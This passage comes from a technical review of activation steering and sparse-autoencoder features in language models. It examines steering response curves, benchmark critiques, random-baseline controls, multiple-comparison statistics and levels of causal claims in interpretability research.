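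The probability of "sad" peaks at a strength of about 2.2 and then falls, because the vector favours "despair" even more. The combined probability of the two words follows an S-shaped curve that levels off near 100%, so someone who measured only "sad" would wrongly conclude that strong steering backfires. The peak comes from softmax, so we should expect it for any direction that shifts each logit in proportion to the strength, including an SAE feature's direction when its effect is roughly proportional.

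The theory also predicts that, at small strengths, steering raises the model's loss by about $\alpha^2/2$ times the variance of $M$, averaged over contexts, which is the Fisher estimate again. In the example, a strength of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.027 nats and the combined probability of the two sad words from 21% to 31%. A strength of 1 raises the loss by 0.122 nats and the probability to 44%. Doubling the strength therefore roughly doubles the gain in probability but more than quadruples the increase in loss. In this example, the loss can only rise because the model starts out perfectly trained. A real model makes mistakes, so a small amount of steering could improve some of its predictions.

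Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models with vectors for 12 concepts, such as joy, evil and mathematics. At steering strengths near zero, the loss on a million tokens of web text followed the predicted U-shape in every model, and at large strengths it levelled off. They measured each concept's presence by having another language model judge 32 completions for each of 12 prompts. Most of the curves of presence against strength were S-shaped. Some deviated because a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the text degenerated. At a strength of 200, the vector for lying promoted words such as "thieves" and "absurd" but also "truth", so strong steering can bring out a concept's subject matter without the behaviour.

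One suggested method is to find the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then search below it for the value that produces the most of the concept at an acceptable loss. The strength at which the concept peaks varies with the context, so one strength will not suit every prompt.

### Plateaus

A response curve can also be flat near zero. Researchers call this an activation plateau when edits up to a certain length barely change the output and longer ones change it quickly. To look for plateaus, they use a perturbation-length curve, which plots the KL divergence from the unedited output as an edit in a fixed direction gets longer. Plateaus may result from superposition, because a network whose features constantly interfere with one another would perform better if its later layers were less sensitive to small disturbances.

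A curve can look flat for small edits even without a plateau, because KL divergence grows with the square of the length when edits are small. An edit a tenth as long has about a hundredth of the effect, which is hard to see on an ordinary graph. Doubling the length is a simple way to tell the difference. If the divergence rises fourfold, the curve is an ordinary parabola, but if it rises twentyfold, the edit has probably crossed a threshold.

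Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that sampling can also create an apparent plateau. If steering increases the probability that a concept appears in a response tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, a researcher who samples 32 responses will most likely see no examples either way, although the change would be visible in the logits.

If the plateau is real, a single test at low strength cannot rule out an effect, because a feature with no measurable effect at half its usual maximum activation may have a large one at the maximum. The plateau would also mean that doubling the activation does not double the effect, even well inside the natural range.

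### Features that respond to text and features that produce it

Some features have little useful effect at any strength. Arad and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two features of Gemma-2 models. The first, in layer 8, is active on the word "primary". Moderate steering with it produces unremarkable text about a teacher, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The second, in layer 22, promotes the word "hair". At a well-chosen strength, the model writes a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at a higher strength it keeps repeating "hair".

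Arad and colleagues call the first an input feature and the second an output feature. To tell the two apart, they list the 20 output tokens that a feature's virtual weights promote most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on those tokens. To get the output score, they run the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strengthen the feature by 10 times the activation of the prompt's most active feature. They then measure how much the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens rises, adjusting for that token's rank. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" feature scores 0 and 0.81.

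Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. High input scores were common in the first half of each model and high output scores in the last third, and few features scored high on both. This complicates the usual practice of choosing a feature by reading the texts that activate it. They also cite Anthropic's earlier *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), a case study on social biases, as evidence that a feature's activations need not match its effect on the output.

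Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average number of promoted tokens per generated text from between 0.5 and 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. The test is partly circular because it counts the same tokens that the features were selected for promoting. A fairer test would have an independent judge decide whether the text expresses the concept.

### AxBench and its critics

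*AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, provides such a judge. A language model gives each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2. *AxBench* concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs.

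Arad and colleagues replied by steering only with features that had high output scores. The table compares their results on Gemma-2-9B with those from AxBench. (LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and the difference-of-means method adds the same kind of vector that Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied.)

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (AxBench) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (AxBench) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
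| Difference of means (AxBench) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all features (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is roughly right compared with AxBench's figures. But the paper's unfiltered features already scored higher than AxBench's. Within the paper's set-up, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by only 21% at layer 31, so something other than filtering accounts for much of the gain over AxBench at layer 31.

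In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) made a different objection, that AxBench had used poor labels and a single strength for every feature. They labelled features with the tags that users had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, so a feature often active in posts tagged "baseball" could receive that label. They clamped each feature at values from 100 to 575 and chose the best value for each, using separate responses for choosing and for scoring.

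On several forums, Jørgensen and Hansen's features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA. Prompting was still better overall, though it had little advantage on the rating for including the concept. I would be cautious about the comparison with LoRA because its score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting did better on Jørgensen and Hansen's simpler labels than on those concepts, and LoRA might have too. They call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for testing labels than for running a product.

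It remains unclear how useful the output score is. Jørgensen and Hansen found that dropping it from their selection changed the results only modestly. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested it on 500 pairs of features and concepts in Gemma-2-2B, measuring average steering quality as the filter kept more or fewer pairs. A new filter, based on descriptions of what activates a feature and what the feature changes, beat the output score by 30.5% and no filter by 23.2%, which implies that the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. A feature can strongly promote its top tokens while its label describes something else, in which case a high output score does not help with steering towards the label.

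### Whether interpretable features steer better

Wang and colleagues compared whole SAEs to test whether the more interpretable ones also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each sampled feature and then predict which new texts would activate it. To measure steering, they used AxBench's ratings. Kendall's rank correlation between the two measures was 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with hundreds of active features per token.

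They then selected features by how much strengthening each one changes a quantity they call token confidence, the average negative log-probability of the *k* most likely next tokens. (They describe lower values as more confident, but with *k* = 2 the value is 0.69 for probabilities of 50% and 50%, and 2.3 for 99% and 1%. This does not affect the selection, which uses only the size of the change.)

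| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both methods helped in all three models. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, although the gains calculated from the averages in the table are 41%, 37% and 13%. They also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best, which may have inflated the scores.

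They claim that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes after this selection. But the correlation they report, −0.069 with an uncertainty range that includes zero, is between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection. If one SAE improves from 0.1 to 0.2 and a more interpretable one from 0.2 to 0.4, both gain 100%, but the second still steers twice as well. The result shows that interpretability does not predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, but the most interpretable SAEs may still have their modest advantage in steering.

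### Removing the same feature in many contexts

Even a well-chosen feature may affect different tokens in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They take up to 64 contexts in which a feature is active, run the model on the SAE's reconstruction of each with and without the feature, and record the change in every token's logit. Each context gives one vector of changes, and together the vectors form a cloud.

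The researchers scale each vector to length 1 and calculate the average cosine between pairs. The average is 1 if removing the feature always shifts the logits in the same direction, and about 0 if the shifts are unrelated. When there is no single shared direction, they test for other patterns, such as two opposite directions, a few separate clusters, or a spread confined to a few dimensions.

They compared two kinds of feature in Gemma-2-2B, using three SAEs with about 65,000 features each, all trained on the residual stream after layer 12. Value-like features carry fixed information, such as the country a city is in. To find them, the researchers looked for the features that had to be swapped to make the model place Paris in Japan while leaving its other attributes alone. Pointer-like features support an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as finding an earlier occurrence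 of a random sequence of words and copying whatever came next. The researchers selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples in one of four such tasks. (One task was translation, which also draws on stored knowledge.)

| Features | Number analysed | One consistent direction | Some other low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 (0.06%) | 14.0% |
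| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 36.3% |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 30.3% |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 (1.3%) | 1.3% |

The value-like counts exclude features with fewer than eight usable contexts, and the pointer-like count includes a feature once for each task it was selected for. The last column omits opposite directions and separate clusters, which were rare.

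The effects rarely had a consistent direction for either kind, but the two kinds differed in how often the effects had any simple structure. The examples suggest why. A copying feature may help to produce "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so removing it lowers different logits in each. Such features can still be essential. Removing nine of them together from the TopK SAE cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, far more than removing similarly active features did.

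These percentages probably understate how consistent the features are in practice, because the cosine weights every token in the vocabulary equally. Suppose that removing a feature always lowers the logit of "France" by 1 and shifts each of 256,000 other tokens randomly up or down by 0.01. The random part has a squared length of 25.6, compared with 1 for "France", so the average cosine is only about 0.04. The method would detect no shared direction, even though the effect on the answer was identical every time. Weighting each token by its probability, as the Fisher estimate does, would show how much of the variation matters.

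The study also removed features at their natural strengths, whereas people who steer usually increase them, often far beyond their normal range. Outputs may become more alike at such strengths, as in the limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe. A feature could therefore seem to control the output reliably at 10 times its maximum and still have inconsistent effects in ordinary text. The results cover only one layer of one small model. They cast doubt on general labels, such as "raises the logit of France", that are given to a feature after tests on a few prompts.

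### Steering that works only on average

The same problem affects steering vectors built without an SAE. Braun studied 36 behaviours of Llama 2 7B Chat using questions with two possible answers, one of which matches the behaviour. The vector for each behaviour is the average activation on matching answers minus the average on the others. Braun applied it at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, averaged the difference between the two answers' logits at each strength, and fitted a straight line to these averages. The slope of the line is the behaviour's steerability.

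Steering can have a good average slope and still fail on some prompts. If steering at strength 1 raises the logit difference by 2 on seven prompts and lowers it by 1 on three, the average gain is 1.1, even though the effect is in the wrong direction on 30% of the prompts. Braun therefore also reports the share of prompts on which steering reduces the logit difference. Anyone testing an SAE feature could do the same, and should also plot the logit difference against steering strength, since a straight line fitted to a curve that rises and then falls can have a slope of zero.

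Two properties of the training examples predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably. The first was agreement in direction. Each question gives one difference between its matching and non-matching activations, and steering worked better when these differences pointed the same way. The second was separation along the steering direction, measured as

$$d' = \frac{\lvert\mu_+-\mu_-\rvert}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

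where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the matching (+) and non-matching (−) activations. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 1, $d'$ is 2, and the groups overlap only moderately. If the standard deviations are 4, it is 0.5, and they overlap almost completely.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. Seven ways of wording the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and mostly on the same behaviours. This result fits the conclusion, because better wording would not help if no single direction were adequate. It also weakens the case for calling any one of those vectors the model's representation of the behaviour.

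### Steering towards an answer label

Even reliable steering may work for the wrong reason. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines a task in which a model decides whether one statement entails or contradicts another. When the tested models get a contradiction wrong, they tend to answer "entailment", so nearly all their successes on contradictions end in "contradiction" and nearly all their failures end in "entailment". A vector made by subtracting failures from successes will therefore contain the direction for the word "contradiction", whether or not it contains anything about logic.

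Adding such a vector raises accuracy on contradictions. To check whether this reflects better reasoning, researchers can apply the vector to pairs where the right answer is "entailment". With a vector made by a related method, principal component analysis, accuracy on those pairs fell to 44.2%, worse than guessing between two labels. Proposed remedies include balancing the labels among the successes and failures, removing the part of the vector that directly promotes the answer words, and swapping the labels in the training examples.

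*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis: We Are Not Probing or Steering Concepts* (2026) uses a similar check on questions about social bias and safety. The researchers make a vector from correct minus wrong answers on "aligned" questions, where a separate measure of the candidate answers favours the correct one. They then apply it at eleven strengths, including zero, to new aligned questions and to "conflict" questions, where the measure favours the wrong answer. A vector for correctness should help on both kinds of question, whereas one that only strengthens whatever the measure already favours should help on aligned questions and do harm on conflict questions. Both vectors could produce the same dose-response curve on aligned questions, so the conflict questions are needed to distinguish them.

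## Controls and statistics

Steering a feature can change behaviour for a reason other than the one on its label, and steering an unrelated feature may have the same effect. If removing the sadness feature lowers a logit difference by 0.5, we can't interpret that number until we know what happens when we remove something unrelated to sadness. Controls provide that comparison. Each one keeps most of the experiment the same and rules out a different alternative explanation.

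| Control | Rival explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Any edit of this size would have the same effect |
| Another feature of equal activation strength | Removing any equally active feature would have the same effect |
| SAE with frozen random parts | Any large dictionary would score as well, even without learned directions or activations |
| SAE trained on an untrained network | The score reflects the text or the architecture, not what the model learned |
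| Toy model with known features | The metric gives high scores to SAEs that miss the true features |

### Random directions and matched features

If steering adds a sadness vector of length 6, the simplest control adds a random vector of length 6 at the same tokens. Both edits lengthen the residual stream by similar amounts, as long as neither direction was already strongly present, so normalisation weakens the rest of the stream about equally. If only the sadness vector makes the text gloomier, the size of the edit cannot be the reason.

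This control is easy to beat, though. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/48 with any given direction, so a random edit of length 6 moves the stream by only about 0.125 along a direction that matters for the answer. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a harder control draws random vectors with the same covariance as the model's activations and scales them to the right length. Researchers should also use many random vectors, since a single one might have an unusually large or small effect.

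For ablation, a better comparison is another feature that is about as active at the same token. Suppose the sadness feature has strength 6, and a researcher also removes 20 features with strengths between 5 and 7, one at a time. If removing each of these lowers the logit difference by 0.3 to 0.7, a drop of 0.5 from removing the sadness feature is unremarkable. If none of them lowers it by more than 0.05, the sadness feature stands out. A feature no different from the other 20 would have the largest effect only one time in 21.

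Random features from the whole dictionary make poor controls. So few features are active at any one token that a random one is almost certainly inactive, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Hoang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their copying features with similarly active ones.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

These controls test one feature at a time. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests the scores used to judge whole SAEs, by training SAEs with some parts kept at or near their random starting values. In the frozen-decoder version, every decoder direction keeps its starting value while the encoder learns normally. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder vectors stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction can move,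 but its cosine with its starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

The researchers compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on four measures. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality. Automated interpretability measures how well a language model's description of a feature predicts which texts activate it. For sparse probing, they picked the one feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive and negative reviews, and trained a classifier on it. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both automated interpretability and sparse probing.

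The causal editing test swaps feature values between two subjects, as in the earlier example of Paris and Japan. Its score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would never change the intended fact but would leave the others alone, so it would also score about 0.5.

The table gives the results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

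| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that the current measures cannot establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

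"Match" is too strong for some of these results. The main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen one for editing, but no single baseline did well on everything. Across three layers in two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per SAE, a difference that isn't significant could still be real.

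Which part is random also matters, because automated interpretability and probing depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have a trained encoder, so the frozen encoder is the relevant control for these measures. It did noticeably worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 on interpretability. That is still surprisingly many for features with random encoder vectors.

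The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because training can give every feature a large learned component. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target, whereas two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues partly address this problem by tightening the limit to 0.95, which reduces the reachable cosine to about 0.31. Under the tighter limit, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637.

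The editing test had little power in some settings, where a near-tie is very weak evidence about either SAE. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and every baseline scored between 0.49 and 0.51, all close to the score for doing nothing. In Llama-3-8B, one baseline had an explained variance of zero and a probing score at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

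### SAEs trained on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained the SAEs as usual and randomised the language model instead. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had the weights from before training. Others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix, with or without the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input).

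They added a control that should fail. It used the trained model but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the word "papers" had a different vector each time it appeared.

For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features and used them to judge whether other passages had the right tokens marked. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while those for the version with inconsistent token vectors stayed near chance. Trained and randomised scores differed more in the smallest models. Reconstruction scores were also often similar between trained and randomised models.

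Untrained networks can produce interpretable features because they still process each token consistently. A random network converts "Stark" into roughly the same unusual vector wherever it occurs, and an SAE can learn to detect that vector. One feature from a randomised network was active on "Stark" in the names of an orchestra from Starkville and a lighting company, and in "Tony Stark". A feature in the trained model was active on "Development" in phrases about economic development. Both features are easy to describe, but the first can arise without training the network.

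Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate trained models from randomised ones, the entropy of a feature's activation across different tokens. The entropy is 0 if all of the activation falls on one token and about 2.08 nats if it is spread equally over eight. Average entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but tended to stay lower in the randomised ones.

A feature can have high entropy without being meaningful. The version with inconsistent token vectors had the highest entropy, but nobody could explain its features. Only the trained model had some features with both high entropy and good descriptions, meaning that they responded to many different tokens with something in common.

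### Whether the metric or the feature is at fault

A defender of SAEs can reply that these results discredit the metrics rather than the features. If a test is so easy that good and bad methods both score well, their equal scores don't show that the good method fails. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not show that SAEs fail to find learned features, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their own results as a critique of evaluation methods.

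The entropy results support this defence, because they show a difference that the interpretability scores did not. But if the defence is right, an average interpretability score of 0.9 is no longer evidence that an SAE found what the model learned, just as the novelist's full marks are no longer evidence of being able to write. Anyone who claims that an SAE did find this needs a test that the random baseline fails.

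Evidence about particular features can remain convincing even when the average scores are not. The averages cover 100 or 200 randomly chosen features, while the evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge feature is where it is active and what Claude wrote when researchers strengthened it. Claude wrote coherent sentences about being the bridge, which no edit would make an untrained network do.

### Toy models with known features

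Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When every feature was equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features matched one of its directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

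When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all among the most common. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity here, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the features. TopK's advantage may be specific to the artificial data, since its frozen versions were again competitive on Gemma-2-2B.

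A cosine match does not guarantee that the SAE feature is active at the right times either. Bal tested this in the toy network described earlier, which represents 22 of its 32 features well. He trained a good TopK SAE and a deliberately degraded one, and counted a true feature as recovered if its absolute cosine with some decoder direction was at least 0.90. He then presented each true feature on its own 500 times and checked whether the matching SAE feature was ever active.

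He also removed the matching feature and calculated its ablation specificity, which is the drop in the intended output divided by the average change in the other outputs. After finding that small differences in computation affected his results, he repeated the audit with a fully deterministic program.

| Result of the repeated audit | Good SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| True features with a match, out of 22 | 22 | 18 |
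| Matches that were never active | 2 | 3 |
| Median ablation specificity (95% interval) | 134 (107 to 167) | 68 (22 to 106) |

Most of the matches had a specific effect, and a minority had none. The paper's abstract gives a much higher proportion for the degraded SAE, but that figure comes from the original run, includes pairs below the 0.90 threshold and did not recur in the repeated audit. On another operating system, rounding differences changed the degraded SAE's count from 3 of 18 to 4 of 19.

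The inactive matches had cosines of at least 0.986, so a stricter threshold would not have removed them all. They arose because the toy network stores some features in pairs that point in opposite directions. The SAE learned one direction for each pair, and because its encoder cannot output negative values, the SAE feature is active for one member of the pair and never for the other. A comparison that ignores the cosine's sign counts both members as recovered.

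This explains all five inactive matches in the table. A comparison that kept the sign would have rejected them all, so the result is mainly a warning about how researchers calculate matches. Pushing the SAE feature below zero still raised the output for the missing member of each pair, and affected that output at least 143 times as much as the others. A feature can therefore be useful for steering towards a concept even if it can't be used to detect it.

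Bal also ran the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small with 83 concepts. Only seven had a match, even at a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven was never active. One case in seven is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to 58%. This is a toy study by a single author, with one training run per SAE in the repeated audit, so it shows that the failure can happen and why, but not how common it is in language models.

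### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. These places passed the test by chance, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability research has a similar problem. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted the sentiment better than chance.

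The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so every positive result was a fluke. A random network, however, still passes on information about its input, including whether a review contains "awful" or "wonderful", so a classifier can find real information there. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network has learned to represent sentiment. Correcting for multiple tests removes flukes, but only a comparison with an untrained network addresses this mistake.

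Méloux and colleagues therefore propose running the same analysis on the trained network and on randomised copies of it. With 19 copies, a trained network no different from the copies would rank first one time in 20, which matches the usual 5% significance threshold. When they applied such a test to classifiers trained on activations, some discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller. They still call the test a very low bar, because a feature can pass it and have the wrong label.

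More broadly, they propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first specifies which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. For the sadness feature, the question might be how much the logit difference changes on prompts of a certain kind when the researcher clamps the feature at several strengths. The allowed explanations might be straight lines, and the error measure might be squared error. The data then determine the best line and how uncertain its slope is.

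Suppose the average slope over 50 prompts is 0.40, with a standard deviation of 1.0 between prompts. The standard error is 1.0/√50, or about 0.14, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.68. An effect of zero is unlikely, but reporting only "the feature has an effect of 0.40" makes the estimate look much more precise than it is.

More data will not help if several explanations fit equally well. In the earlier example where the output is the larger of two equal features, we cannot tell from single ablations whether the output depends on both features or on neither. Méloux and colleagues call such a question non-identifiable and trace many of the field's unstable results to this problem. They present their framework as tentative. It lets the researcher choose the questions, and its practical benefit is that the researcher has to state that choice.

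### Testing thousands of features

The multiple-comparisons problem from the dead salmon study is worse for SAEs because they have so many features. If a researcher tests 10,000 features that have no effect on an answer, and accepts any result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, about 500 will pass.

Even when some features in the dictionary have real effects, most discoveries can be false. If 100 of the 10,000 features have a real effect and a test at the 5% threshold detects 80% of them, the researcher finds 80 real features and about 495 false ones, so 86% of the discoveries are wrong. Trying several strengths, token positions or comparison tokens adds tests. With 20 inert features, five strengths and three positions, there are 300 tests, and about 15 would pass by chance.

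Selection also exaggerates the size of effects. If 10,000 inert features have measured effects that vary randomly around zero with a standard error of 0.1, the largest will typically be near 0.39. On new prompts, the expected measurement for that feature is zero. Méloux and colleagues note the same problem in neuroscience, where non-independent analyses inflated reported correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

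The simplest remedy is to choose features on one set of prompts and test them on another. If the researcher tests only the 20 most promising of the 10,000 inert features on new prompts, about one will pass by chance instead of 500, and selection will no longer inflate its measured effect. The two sets of prompts should differ in more than a name or a number, because a feature that reacts to a quirk of one template will pass again on a near copy.

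### Controlling the false discovery rate

Even 20 tests need a correction for multiple comparisons. Bonferroni, the strictest common method, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which makes any false discovery unlikely but misses many real effects. With 10,000 tests, the threshold for each feature would be 0.0005%.

Researchers who can tolerate a few mistakes can control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected proportion of discoveries that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It starts from each feature's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the feature had no effect. With *m* features and a target rate of $\alpha$, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

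$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,\alpha}{m}$$

and accepts the first *k* features. Take five features with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.6, and a target of 5%. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three features pass. Bonferroni would accept only the first.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that the usual ways of validating features don't control the false discovery rate. Ablation, for example, provides evidence about a feature's effect but doesn't correct for the number of features tested. The paper uses Model-X knockoffs, which give every feature an artificial partner that has the same statistical relationships with the other features but carries no extra information about the outcome. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the outcome sufficiently better than its partner. Some partners predict better than their features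 by chance, and the number that do gives an estimate of how many false discoveries to expect. Knockoffs test whether a feature's activation helps predict an outcome, so a positive result doesn't show that changing the feature would change the outcome.

### A sequential ablation test

Ordinary p-values also assume that the researcher chose the number of prompts in advance. Someone who runs 50 prompts, finds nothing, adds 50 more and stops as soon as the result looks significant will produce too many false discoveries. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, ICML 2026 workshop) proposes an ablation test that remains valid whenever the researcher stops.

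The test uses e-values, which work like the winnings from a bet. A simple version starts with a stake of 1 and removes the feature on one prompt after another. Each removal that lowers the logit difference multiplies the stake by 1.5, and any other removal multiplies it by 0.5. If the feature is inert, so that a fall is no more likely than a rise, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the researcher continues. Eight falls in a row would bring it to 25.6.

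To handle many features, Khera uses a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values called e-BH. It sorts them from largest to smallest and finds the largest *k* for which

$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{m}{k\,\alpha}$$

Its guarantee holds however the features depend on one another, whereas the ordinary procedure's guarantee requires independence or certain kinds of positive dependence. This is useful for SAEs, whose features overlap and often activate together.

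On artificial data with known answers, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs at a target of 5%, and it found features in proportion to the size of their effects. That suggests it is cautious and will miss weak features. Khera then tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 Small on the kind of sentence about Mary and John that Makelov and colleagues used. Six passed, and five of those have published interpretations that fit the task. By the formula, accepting six of 89 features requires each of the six to have an e-value of at least 297, which would take 15 falls in a row in the simple betting version.

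Knockoffs found none of the 89 on the same data, but they tested for a different relationship and relied on a Gaussian approximation, which fits poorly when most activations are exactly zero. The result therefore doesn't show that knockoffs are worse in general. The guarantee for the six features concerns the expected proportion of false discoveries, not any particular feature, and it holds only if the researcher chose the candidates without using the test prompts. Like any test that removes one feature at a time, the method can miss a feature that has a backup.

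A feature can also pass with an effect too small to matter. Removing almost any active feature changes the output slightly, so with enough prompts a researcher could show that nearly all of them have some effect. It is more useful to test whether the effect is larger than that of equally active features on the same prompts. In the betting version, the researcher would separately remove the sadness feature and a randomly chosen, equally active feature on each prompt, and increase the stake only when removing the sadness feature lowers the logit difference more.

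## Deciding how strong a causal claim the tests support

If removing the sadness feature reliably lowers the logit difference more than removing equally active features does, the experiment directly supports the claim that the feature affects the answer. The claims that the feature is necessary for the answer, or that the model uses it to infer John's mood, go beyond this result.

### Three levels of causal claim

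Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy. Association claims describe what occurs together. Intervention claims describe what happens, usually on average, when somebody changes something. Counterfactual claims describe what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level does not by itself establish a claim at the next level up.

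Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests, though some prompts, called jailbreaks, get round the refusal.

| Level | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict whether the model refuses? | Someone can read refusal off this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing those activations change how often it refuses? | The edit changes refusals on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or the edit works on new jailbreaks |
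| Counterfactual | Would a certain edit have made the model refuse this jailbreak? | The edit would have changed this response | The edit would change other responses |

Specificity curves and correlations with human ratings are evidence of association. Ablation and steering are interventions.

Joshi and colleagues seem too pessimistic about verifying simple counterfactual claims about a network. They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, partly because someone has to specify what stays fixed. Unlike a doctor, who can't withhold a drug from a patient who has already taken it, a researcher can run the same prompt twice, with and without a feature, and keep everything before the feature's layer identical. The second run shows what the output would have been after that edit.

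It is harder to establish what the model would have written if it had not detected John's sadness. An ablation can show this only if it removes all the information about his sadness and nothing else. The result also depends on the choice of replacement value.

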